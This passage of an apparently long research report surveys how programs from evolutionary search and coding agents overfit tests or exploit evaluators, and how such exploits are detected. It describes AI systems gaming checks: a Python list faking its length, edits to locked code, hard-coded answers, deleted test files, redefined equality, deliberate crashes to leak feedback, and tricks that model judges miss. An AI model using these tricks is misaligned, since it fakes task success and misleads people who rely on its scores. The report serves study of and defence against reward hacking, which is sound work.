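| Kali (deletion only) | 27 | 3 |

By this count, 80% to 89% of the apparent repairs were wrong. The IBM rates are much lower, but the two studies judged patches differently. Qi and colleagues examined each patch and, for every incorrect one, found or wrote a test that exposed the error. Ahmed and colleagues relied on existing tests, which would miss some errors.

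Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added the tests that had exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on those bugs. It found no patches. One likely reason is that its edits could rarely produce a correct fix. A later tool could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could construct only three of those patches. The score also gave little guidance, because most of the bugs had just one failing test. The original program already passed all the others, so no partial repair could score higher.

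Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, studied two newer tools, SPR and Prophet, in 16 configurations. Of all the patches a tool could construct for a bug, typically at most one was correct. Wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common.

Smith and colleagues, who found the overfitted patch for the median of three numbers, ran the clearest early experiment with separate tests. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs from a university programming course. For each program, the instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment and a tool generated another from a correct solution, so the researchers could repair a program with one set and judge the repair with the other.

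GenProg and RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call TrpAutoRepair, were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix something. Test suites that exercised more of the code led to better patches, as did using the instructor's tests instead of generated ones.

The students could submit their homework as often as they liked, which left a record of their own repairs. After each submission, an automatic grader told them only how many tests they had passed. Smith and colleagues found that the students also overfitted to those tests, and that the repair tools did no worse than the students.

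## How do evolved programs come to exploit errors in the evaluator?

An evaluator usually measures something simpler than what people want from a program. For example, it may count the points in a list, assuming the list is an ordinary one. A candidate that breaks that assumption can get a high score without doing the task, and the search then treats it as a success.

### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve experiments

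Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One mathematician in their study reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". In the case mentioned earlier, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list with its own definition of length. The study doesn't include the code, but a few lines of Python show how such a trick could work. Suppose the task is to place as many points as possible on a sphere with no two too close together, and the score is the number of points.

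```python
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000

def place_points():
    return LongList(ten_valid_points)
```

An evaluator that loops over the points finds ten of them, all correctly spaced. When it then calls `len` to compute the score, Python runs the candidate's definition and returns 1,000.

The formula for the score can also contain a loophole. Another participant wanted to cut every edge in a set with as few hyperplanes as possible (a hyperplane is a flat surface in any number of dimensions). The number of hyperplanes gave the search little guidance, so the participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving credit for solutions that cut most of the edges, with a high penalty for each edge missed. If the penalty is too small, a program can raise its score by missing edges. For example, if a program loses 1 point for each hyperplane and 0.2 for each missed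 edge, using one fewer hyperplane and missing three more edges raises its score by 0.4 points.

In their AlphaEvolve runs, Georgiev and colleagues also found programs that exploited loopholes. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but an evaluator may check only a finite set of points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) is zero at each of those points and negative everywhere else, so it passes if the evaluator allows for rounding error. Georgiev and colleagues also had trouble when an evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model, because programs could exploit the model's mistakes. Kramár and colleagues, who evolved probes with AlphaEvolve, found an even simpler fault: missing responses had counted as successes.

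The AlphaEvolve interface includes a critique agent, a language model that reads the setup before the search starts and looks for known causes of exploits. Bäuerle and colleagues found it good at catching common exploits, but others still appeared during the searches. The mathematicians often ran a short experiment, watched it, changed the setup and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments contained an exploit.

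### How one exploit takes over a population

An exploit only has to appear once. If one edit in a thousand introduces it, the chance that it appears is about 39% in a run of 500 iterations (1 − 0.999^500) and 78% in a run of 1,500. A person testing one program would probably never see such a rare mistake, but a long search is likely to produce it and then select it.

An exploit can spread quickly when a search draws most parents from the highest-scoring programs. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used five islands with at most five programs each. They drew 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island by score and 30% from the rest. The top fifth of five programs is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score immediately becomes the parent of 70% of the island's new programs.

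Suppose that half of an exploit's offspring keep the exploit, and that a full island drops its lowest-scoring program when a better one arrives. If the island contains *j* exploits, the chance that the next new program is also an exploit is

½ × (0.7 + 0.3 × (*j* − 1)/4)

This chance rises from 35% with one exploit to 46% with four. On average, exploits fill the island after about ten new programs. The islands exchange their best programs after every 50 new programs, or about ten per island. The exploit could therefore take over its own island around the first exchange and reach all the others by the second.

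OpenEvolve's grid slows the spread of an exploit, because a legitimate program can keep its cell until an exploit of similar length and structure replaces it. But exploits can also spread through the prompts. Even when the parent is legitimate, the prompt may include an exploit among the top-scoring examples, and the model may copy it.

### A cache-compression program that compressed nothing

Poudel and colleagues found an exploit of this kind when they used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for shrinking a language model's KV cache (its stored intermediate results). Each candidate had one function that scored every token's importance and another that used those scores to choose which tokens to keep. During the search, a candidate was supposed to discard 83% of the tokens. The evaluator then measured how well a language model did on RULER, a set of 13 tasks about long texts, with what was left in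 the cache.

The researchers ran four 500-iteration searches from a weak scoring rule to see whether OpenEvolve could find a good one by itself. Two of the searches produced programs that scored 95.6. The language model scores 95.7 with no compression at all, so the researchers became suspicious, checked which tokens the two programs kept, and found that both kept every token.

The cause was a small edit to the last line of the second function.

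```python
# Original: returns the k best positions
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]

# After the edit: returns every position
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The `argpartition` function rearranges the positions so that the *k* best come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. Without these five characters, the function returns all the positions in a different order. For a text of 4,096 tokens, it should have returned about 700 positions.

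The code around the candidate function kept whatever positions it returned, and the evaluator didn't count them. The score depended only on the accuracy of the answers, which is usually highest when nothing is missing from the cache. A program that discarded positions as intended therefore had almost no chance of matching the score of one that kept them all. Most programs failed the first stage of the cascade, but a program that kept everything would pass easily, so offspring that inherited the exploit survived far more often than ordinary candidates.

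Omitting a slice is an ordinary programming mistake, and there is no evidence of deliberate cheating. The model was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that the researchers ran on their own hardware.

Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters without changing the evolved scoring rules, then ran both programs on the full benchmark. This time, the programs had to discard 88% of the tokens. The table compares the two programs with FRC, the best rule from the researchers' main search, and with three existing methods.

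| Method | Score with 88% discarded |
|---|---|
| No compression | 95.7 |
| FRC | 84.6 |
| AdaSnapKV | 70.6 |
| ChunkKV | 69.2 |
| First evolved program, corrected | 68.2 |
| SnapKV | 67.2 |
| Second evolved program, corrected | 27.0 |

Part of the drop from 95.6 comes from the harsher compression. ChunkKV, for example, scores 85.1 when it discards 83% of the tokens and 69.2 when it discards 88%. Another table in the paper lists 73.6 for the first program, which appears to be its corrected score at 83%. If so, the exploit added about 22 points. The paper is inconsistent on whether the 95.6 came from the small sample used in the search or from the full benchmark, but a program that discards nothing should score about the same on either.

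The first program's scoring rule was about as good as some hand-designed methods, while the second program's was very poor. The exploit may have contributed, because once a program keeps every token, its scoring rule no longer affects the result and selection stops favouring good rules. But the two searches that didn't find the exploit also ended badly, with scores of 28.9 and 20.6, so the second program may just have come from a weak search.

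The researchers then changed the evaluator to check at every stage that a candidate returns the required number of positions, with no repeats and none outside the text. For rules that keep whole blocks of tokens, the check allows for rounding to a whole block. If a candidate fails the check, the evaluator now marks it invalid instead of giving it a quality score.

### The same fault in locked code

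The exploit also appeared in a longer search of 1,500 iterations on 12 islands, where only the scoring rule was editable. The function that chooses which tokens to keep was outside the editable region, and according to a comment in the file, the markers protected the scoring logic.

At iteration 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 on the larger of its two test samples. It combined the same three measures of importance as FRC, in different proportions, and came within about half a point of FRC's score at that level of compression. None of the four shorter searches found this combination.

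At iteration 1,264, another program became the best, with a score of 95.6. An edit had again removed `[-k:]`, this time from the function outside the editable region. The exploit arose in a different lineage on another island, and by the end the search had lost the program from iteration 1,073. Poudel and colleagues still reported that earlier program as the search's result and discarded the later one as a measurement error. Two companion searches had stalled before saving any results, so they call the discovery at iteration 1,073 only suggestive.

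The paper doesn't fully explain how the exploit passed the evaluator. According to one appendix, this search already required the number of kept tokens to match the budget, but a program that kept every token should have failed that check. The evaluator was most likely not running the check yet.

### Why the markers did not stop the edit

OpenEvolve, as Poudel and colleagues ran it, did not check whether the text an edit replaced was inside the marked editable region, so the model could change the locked function as easily as the scoring rule.

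The prompt may also have contributed to the failure. In explaining what went wrong, the paper reports that OpenEvolve's default prompt asked for improvements to the program without mentioning the markers. Elsewhere, it describes the prompt as asking for changes to the marked region, so it isn't certain what the model read. The comment was in the file either way. Earlier in the same search, another edit outside the marked region had cut the data available to the scoring rule from 22 fields to 5.

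Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would reject any edit whose passage first appears outside the editable region, and would add a sentence to the prompt explaining the rule. These changes should have stopped the exploit at iteration 1,264. They would not have stopped the two earlier ones, because those searches allowed the model to edit the function that chose the tokens. Counting the kept tokens would have caught all three exploits.

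It is unclear whether OpenEvolve has since fixed the problem. Poudel and colleagues cite a bug report and two proposed code changes, but don't say whether the project adopted the changes. They give their version as 0.5.1, but the release from 28 September 2026 is numbered 0.4.0, so it's hard to tell which code they used. Harshith35 complains in *Candidate evaluation issue*, a bug report numbered after both proposed changes, that the model edits code outside the markers. The report doesn't show whether OpenEvolve applied those edits.

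The README for version 0.4.0 doesn't mention enforcing the markers. It advises users to list in the prompt what the model must not change, and describes an optional function, `admit`, which can refuse a candidate before it enters the population. Users could write an `admit` function that rejects any candidate whose code outside the markers differs from the seed's. Airbus' *hub.solver.openevolve.code_utils*, a module for using OpenEvolve with the company's planning software, includes a function that makes this comparison, and Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends the same check to AlphaEvolve users.

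### Vesper and its reviewer agent

Fixed checks like these catch only faults that someone has thought of. In May 2026, Ishibashi and colleagues tried a more general approach with Vesper, a system in which a second AI agent reviews each new program. They compared it with OpenEvolve on the task of packing 26 circles into a unit square, which is scored by the sum of the radii.

OpenEvolve calls the language model once for each candidate, while Vesper uses a coding agent that can read files, run its program and fix errors over many steps before submitting a result. After a candidate is scored, a reviewer reads the code and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. If the reviewer flags a program, Vesper doesn't use it as a parent.

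Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens, and the researchers ran each combination of settings twice. They tested two models in Vesper, GPT-5.2-codex and the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini. GPT-5.1-codex-mini always did the reviewing. In some searches, the agents could also look up earlier attempts in a database. The table gives the best valid score from either run and the average number of programs per run.

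| System and model | Reviewer | Database | Programs | Best valid score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vesper, stronger model | Yes | Yes | 568 | 2.63110 | 16.6% |
| Vesper, stronger model | Yes | No | 338 | 2.63599 | 7.8% |
| Vesper, stronger model | No | Yes | 742 | 2.63599 | – |
| Vesper, stronger model | No | No | 452 | 2.63599 | – |
| Vesper, weaker model | Yes | Yes | 87 | 2.61232 | 0% |
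| Vesper, weaker model | Yes | No | 101 | 2.62721 | 0% |
| Vesper, weaker model | No | Yes | 90 | 2.63598 | – |
| Vesper, weaker model | No | No | 110 | 2.63586 | – |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5.2 | No | No | 1,671 | 2.41852 | – |
| OpenEvolve, stronger model | No | No | 1,510 | 2.54142 | – |
| OpenEvolve, weaker model | No | No | 1,487 | 2.48092 | – |

Vesper got better packings than OpenEvolve from far fewer programs, but it cost more at the same token budget. A Vesper search with the stronger model cost about $391, compared with $107 for OpenEvolve with GPT-5.2. In a run that cost about as much as Vesper's, OpenEvolve produced 4,239 programs and reached only 2.502.

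The comparison may understate what OpenEvolve can do, since the project's announcement reported 2.634 on the same problem. OpenEvolve's settings evidently make a large difference. Vesper also differs from OpenEvolve in several ways, so the results don't show how much of Vesper's advantage comes from the coding agent.

### Did the reviewer improve the search?

Without the reviewer, the stronger model's searches recorded impossible scores of more than 10 billion. The circles' total area cannot exceed the square's, so the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. After these searches finished, Ishibashi and colleagues removed every score above 3 from the results.

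They conclude that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but their table doesn't support this. Excluding the impossible scores, the best result without the database is 2.63599 whether or not the reviewer is running. With the database, the best result is lower when the reviewer is running. The reviewer did save people from sorting out the false results afterwards, although a simple rule rejecting scores above 3 would have removed the most obvious ones.

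Ishibashi and colleagues' unreviewed searches still found packings as good as any in the table, which also seems to conflict with their argument that one exploit would make further search almost meaningless. One possible explanation is that the exploits appeared after the search had found its best valid packing. Each figure in the table is the best of two runs, so the impossible score and the valid one may also have come from different runs. Or a coding agent may have recognised that the parent program exploited the evaluator and written a proper solution instead. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report when the exploits appeared or how many later programs descended from them.

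With the stronger model, searches with the reviewer produced about a quarter fewer programs on the same budget. The weaker model's best score was also lower with the reviewer, at 2.62721 compared with 2.63586 without the database. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute this to the tokens used for reviewing. But the reviewer reduced the weaker model's number of programs only from 110 to 101, and with two runs per setting, the difference in scores could easily be chance.

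### Do more capable models find more exploits?

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models exploit the evaluator more often. The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs without the database and 16.6% with it, but none of the weaker model's. (The text gives 29 of 352 programs, or 8.2%, for the first figure, perhaps from only one of the two runs.)

The weaker model wrote fewer programs, but that doesn't explain the difference. If each of the 101 programs it wrote without the database had independently had a 7.8% chance of being flagged, the chance of seeing none flagged would be about 0.03%. However, programs in a search aren't independent, because the model may reuse the same trick. The results also come from only two models and one problem.

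The reviewer's accuracy is also uncertain. It used the weaker of the two models, and Ishibashi and colleagues report no human check of its decisions. It may have flagged unusual but legitimate programs, or been too weak to detect some exploits. The unreviewed searches offer some independent support, though. Only the stronger model's searches recorded impossible scores, and they did so both with and without the database.

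Access to the evaluator may matter as much as ability. The same stronger model produced no impossible scores in OpenEvolve, where it wrote about 1,500 programs per run. In Vesper, the agents worked in a folder that contained both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and they could run tests before submitting. This gave them more chances to find a fault and a way to confirm that exploiting it raised the score. Ishibashi and colleagues did not test a version of Vesper in which the agents had no access to the evaluation code, so their results can't separate the effect of access from that of ability.

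Poudel and colleagues, by contrast, recommend using a more capable model. They think a model with reasoning would be more likely to leave locked code alone, even when nothing enforces the rule, though they did not test this. Both groups could be right, because a stronger model may make fewer accidental mistakes, such as dropping a slice, and still be better at finding a fault in the evaluator.

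## How can overfitting to the tests be detected?

A program's score can rise because the program has improved, overfitted to the tests or exploited the evaluator. Finding out which happened requires evidence that the search did not use.

| Detector | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | The lookup table, and the middle-element program if a test uses an even-length list | The object that counts as equal to everything, if the same code checks the answers |
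| A language model that reads the code | The lookup table and the object that equals everything | A program that was lucky in its timing |
| A check for edited test files | A program that passes because an agent rewrote the expected answers | All of the programs above, since none of them changes a file |
| Checks on the output | The object that equals everything, because it isn't a number | Wrong answers that have the right form |
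| A metric the search doesn't optimise | A program that is fast only in the evaluator's timing test | Mistakes that don't affect the metric |

Most direct comparisons of detectors come from studies of coding agents. An agent usually develops one program at a time, so these studies can show how well a detector works, but not how often evolutionary searches overfit.

### Three detectors on the same programs

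In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) ran three detectors on the same programs and checked the results by hand. They used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. For each problem, an agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases and a script to run them. It could edit any of these files, so cheating was easy. The researchers had secretly held out 30% of the tests, up to ten.

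The main comparison covered three agents from 2025: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Afterwards, the researchers ran the held-out tests, checked the test files for changes, and had several language models judge the final code. They then reviewed the 27 flagged cases themselves and spot-checked the rest.

Nine problems had faulty or overly strict tests. In one problem, many pairs of numbers are valid answers, but the test accepts only one arbitrary pair, so an agent is unlikely to pass without copying that pair. The table covers the other 145 problems.

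| Result | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest attempt that failed | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard-coded test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test script | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |
| Heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |

A heuristic solution follows some method but doesn't solve the whole problem. For example, one of Claude Code's programs searched every possibility for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. Hard-coding was much more common on the nine faulty problems. Codex did it on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

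On the 145 clear problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in judging the programs from Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. These results are weak evidence that the judges catch cheats reliably, because the percentages in the table imply that only four of those programs had hard-coded answers. A judge that misses half of all cheats would still catch all four about 6% of the time. GPT-3.5 missed all four. There may also be cheats that every detector missed, since people checked few of the unflagged programs.

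The judges were given the problem and the code, but not the tests. One of the faulty problems had a test with a wrong expected answer, and some programs included a special case to pass it. GPT-5 didn't flag these programs, perhaps because the special case looked like an honest mistake without the test for comparison.

The file check flagged only Gemini CLI, which deleted test files on five or six problems (the paper gives both numbers) and edited the test script on one. All of these solutions were correct, so the check found unwanted behaviour but no overfitted programs. Gemini CLI deleted the files after the tests had passed, and Gabor and colleagues think the model had learned to clean up after itself.

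### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

On the clear problems, nine programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Two had hard-coded answers, three were heuristic solutions, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Gabor and colleagues treat those four as false alarms because they were looking for cheating, but someone who wants a working program would count all nine as failures.

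Held-out tests also had few chances to help, because 24 of Claude Code's 30 heuristic programs and two of its three hard-coded ones already failed some visible tests. Evolutionary search returns the program with the highest score on the visible tests, so its failures are more likely to be ones that only held-out tests reveal.

Three of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed all the held-out tests because those tests came from an original test set that covered the possible inputs poorly.

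### Held-out tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests deliberately combine features that the specification requires to work together. For a database, one visible test might join two tables, another might group rows, and a held-out test might do both in one query.

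The agents revised their programs over many steps using the visible tests. Some runs followed a single line of revisions, and others used a tree search that could return to an earlier version. None used a population with islands. Scores on the visible tests were close to the maximum in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's gap between visible and held-out scores was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods.

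Gaps were larger for weaker models and for larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of visible tests and no held-out tests. The same tree search had already produced a real compiler that passed 53% of visible tests and 43% of held-out tests, but the search selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

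Deliberate cheating was rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, points out that Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, even though most of it comes from ordinary failures. The held-out tests are also harder, so a program could do worse on them even if the visible tests had never influenced it. The gap therefore measures how much the visible score overstates a program's quality, but it doesn't show how much of the overstatement is due to feedback.

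Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps often grew. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set cut the database gap from 35 points to 9 but widened the compiler gap by 25 points. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the task. One version changed a single expected answer, and another added a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents were told to follow the specification and to stop if a test was wrong. Any program that passed must therefore have broken these rules, so nobody had to judge whether it had cheated.

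The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. In the version with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench ones. Some agents edited the tests or wrote special cases for them. Others wrote code that counted how often the test called a function and returned a different answer on the second call. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any string, similar to the trick in the median example.

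When Zhong and colleagues hid the SWE-bench tests from the agents, the agents passed almost none of the impossible tasks but also solved fewer of the original ones. Making the tests read-only restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but they could still write special cases or redefine equality.

Allowing several submissions with feedback increased both honest and dishonest passes. The average pass rate across models rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the version with contradictory tests.

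These rates don't measure how often agents cheat when the tests are sound. Gabor and colleagues also argue that correcting a wrong test can be desirable, even if the instructions forbid it. But an evolutionary search could still use the idea by adding a test that has a wrong expected answer and doesn't count towards the score. For example, the evaluator could test whether the median of [6, 10] is 999. The correct program, the middle-element program and the lookup table would all fail. The object that equals everything would pass, which would reveal the exploit.

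### How reliable are model judges?

Model judges catch a smaller share of cheating on large codebases than on contest problems. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as judges, they caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks. On SWE-bench, Sonnet caught 42% to 50% and Opus 57% to 65%. In one case that Opus missed, the task was to replace outdated option names in Django, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent wrote code to match the test and described it as backward compatibility, and Opus accepted the explanation.

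*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when it tested six models on 5,021 examples from six datasets. The best model was right more than 93% of the time. But on the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate. Those datasets also contain different tasks and kinds of cheating, so the number of steps may not be the cause.

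Even a low false-alarm rate matters in a long search. The judge with the lowest rate, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean examples. Suppose a search produces 1,000 programs, including ten exploits, and a judge with that false-alarm rate catches nine of them. It would also flag about 22 clean programs, so fewer than a third of the programs it flagged would be exploits.

Judges may detect cheating better when they can compare programs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents TRACE, a human-verified set of cheating examples. According to Kezendirane, the best model's detection rate on TRACE was 63% with comparisons and 45% without. In an evolutionary search, a judge could compare each program with its parent.

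Kezendirane also compared a judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to fixed rules. An agent had to match orders to delivery records, and its score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete. Two rules written for these tricks caught all 14 cases of cheating, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. The judge caught nine, also with one false alarm.

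Kezendirane then scripted a trick that neither the rules nor the judge's instructions mentioned. The trick adds extra orders to the list and completes those instead of the required ones, which raises the share of orders completed. Gemini, the judge, usually described the action correctly but flagged none of the 25 cases as inflating the score.

If a judge decides which programs may become parents in an evolutionary search, as Vesper's reviewer does, programs with exploits it overlooks can survive and pass them on. The same judge is then a poor independent check on the final program.

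### Logs and output checks

A program can try to get around an evaluator without raising its score, so researchers have to check the code or the logs to detect the attempt. Peng and colleagues searched the code and logs of 90 runs for attempts to reach hidden test data. Error messages had revealed the location of the evaluator file in 120 of 131 failed evaluations, but no program used this information.

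Two programs crashed on purpose to send information back to the model. Before writing one of them, the model had checked whether error messages would reach it. That program tried about 150 rules on data it had generated and put their rankings in an error message. Neither program sent back any hidden data. Held-out tests would not have detected this behaviour, because the programs that carried the messages failed evaluation and would never have been finalists.

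Output checks test for properties that every right answer must have. In a list with no repeated numbers, for example, as many numbers are below the median as above it. The middle-element program fails this check on [6, 10] because it returns 10, which has one number below it and none above. The check doesn't require known answers, so an evaluator can run it on thousands of random lists. But it would also accept 7 for [6, 10], where the median is 8, so it can't replace tests with known answers.

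### Metrics that the search does not optimise

If a search optimises speed, testing only correctness on new inputs can miss overfitting. Gallego ran single-program searches for faster GPU code and measured each final program on a setting the search had not used, such as a new problem size. Of 53 programs at least 5% faster than the seed during the search, 16 did not keep that gain in the new setting. In two of the 16, the hardware was already close to its limit, leaving no room for a gain.

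Nine of the other 14 had tuned their code to the measured settings. Eight of these nine gave correct answers on the new setting but ran more slowly than the seed, so they would have passed a held-out correctness test. One was 8.14 times as fast as the seed during the search but 10% slower afterwards.

Gallego recommends scanning the code for branches that test for particular settings, but this would have missed one of the worst cases. A program with no such branch doubled its speed during the search, then ran at about a third of the seed's speed on the new setting. When the program called one of its rewritten routines many times, the routine needed more of the processor's fastest storage than was available.

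Measuring the whole system can reveal problems that testing one part by itself misses. In an earlier study that accompanies SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up 43 pieces of GPU code, then measured how fast a full AI model trained with the new code. In 73.8% of cases, the code ran faster by itself but training did not speed up. Some of those gains may have been real but too small to affect training, so the figure probably overstates how often overfitting occurred.

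### How many held-out tests are enough?

Suppose a program is wrong on a share *p* of the inputs that matter. The chance that *n* random held-out tests all miss the fault is

P(missed) = (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that affects 1% of inputs escapes 100 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300 tests. In general, if a fault affects a fraction *p* of inputs, reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes roughly 3/*p* tests.

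| Inputs affected | Missed by 10 tests | Missed by 100 tests | Tests needed for a 5% chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 2,995 |

Ten tests was the maximum in EvilGenie, so its held-out tests could reliably catch only faults that affected a large share of inputs.

Random tests miss rare cases because they mostly repeat common ones. In a program that handles dates, 29 February occurs about once in 1,461 days, so a set of 100 random dates would miss it 93% of the time. A person who thinks of leap years can cover it with one test. If the test generator never produces a certain kind of input, such as an empty list, running more random tests won't cover it.

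Zhao and colleagues give the example of a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it failed to reject invalid programs. The standard suite doesn't test for this, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

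The choice of held-out inputs also affected the results in *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared three searches built on coding agents, with and without access to the evaluator's code, on filtering noise from signals. Access raised the average score by 0.093 on the signals used in the search, by about 0.052 on new signals of the same kind, and by only 0.009 on signals with different patterns and noise. Held-out tests of the same kind would therefore have revealed only about half of the drop in this advantage. Whether the rest matters depends on how varied the signals will be in use.

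### When a held-out set stops being held out

The sample-size calculation assumes that the researcher chooses one program before running the held-out tests. Suppose instead that a search produces five finalists, each wrong on a different 1% of inputs, and the researcher will accept any that passes all 100 held-out tests. Each has a 37% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90%.

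If a program fails held-out tests and the researcher responds by changing the prompt or the evaluator and rerunning the search, those tests have influenced the search and are now visible tests. Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout to make this kind of reuse safer.

*EvoRank* (2026) describes an evolutionary search for ranking programs that scores candidates on a small dataset and uses a large held-out one to decide which results count. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend reporting private scores alongside public ones for contest problems. Both approaches become less useful if people check the same private data after every search and use the results to plan the next one.

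A held-out test can also leak through the task description. Three of the 12 task descriptions in Gallego's new benchmark accidentally named the held-out setting, and some models wrote special code for it. When he removed those details and repeated the searches, the special code that depended on them disappeared. On one task, the final program's speed on the held-out setting fell from 2.31 times the seed's speed to 0.68 times. But removing the details doesn't help if a model can guess the setting. One program included a special case for a standard cryptographic size that the description no longer mentioned.

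## What reduces overfitting, and what does it cost?

More varied tests help when the existing ones are too narrow, repeated measurement helps when a program scored well by luck, and better checking code helps when programs exploit the evaluator. The table lists the main controls in the order you would meet them when setting up a search. "Untested" marks advice given without a supporting experiment.

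| Control | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader tests | Narrow tests | Mixed | Slower evaluation and more work writing tests |
| Checks on the output | Exploits, some narrow tests | Individual cases | Someone has to think of the right property |
| Isolated scoring code | Exploits | Untested | Extra engineering, less information for the model |
| Enforced editable region | Exploits | Individual cases | Rules out some real improvements |
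| Fixed random seeds | Scores that change between runs | Untested | The search can fit the seeds |
| Several seeds per evaluation | Luck | One search, plus statistics | Multiplies evaluation time |
| Fresh or rotating tests | Narrow tests | One small experiment | Old programs need new scores |
| Less detailed feedback | Narrow tests | Mixed | Can slow real progress |
| Tests written to break candidates | Narrow tests | Several experiments, mostly on training models | Model calls, and some tests are wrong |
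| Separate selection and final tests | Narrow tests, luck | Statistics | Tests that the search cannot use |

### Broader tests

The median evaluator needed at least one list of even length, which a person could have added in a minute. On larger problems, it is harder to know which tests are missing. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems research, and they recommend diverse tests that cover unusual cases. In one problem, a program has to finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. It can use spot instances, which are cheap machines that the cloud provider may take back at any time, or pay full price for reliable ones. Cheng and colleagues report that searches that tested programs on only one pattern of spot availability produced programs that did worse on other patterns.

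The published evidence for this is thin. The experiment in their appendix instead compares a search that used 3% of the training records with one that used all of them. *Let the Barbarians In*, the same team's follow-up, says the two sets of results have similar shapes, with the competing methods in the same order. A small sample was apparently almost as good as a large one on this problem. Perhaps even the small sample contained several patterns of availability. Variety would then matter more than quantity, but neither paper tests that.

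Cheng and colleagues also had a language model classify the failures in 420 records from their searches. About a third were programs that didn't run, and roughly half were searches that stopped making progress. Overfitting, exploits and two other kinds of flawed algorithm together made up the remaining sixth or so. Overfitting's true share could be higher, because an overfitted program looks like a success until someone tests it on new inputs.

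### Checks on the output

Some exploits produce output that is obviously wrong on inspection. One of the systems problems was to spread the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, called experts, evenly across processors. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that a program got a high score for balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert. In another problem, a program had to send data to several cloud regions cheaply, and it cut the apparent cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. Checking that every region received all the data would have caught the omission.

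Such checks take little computing time, but they are hard to think of in advance, and people often add them only after seeing the exploit.

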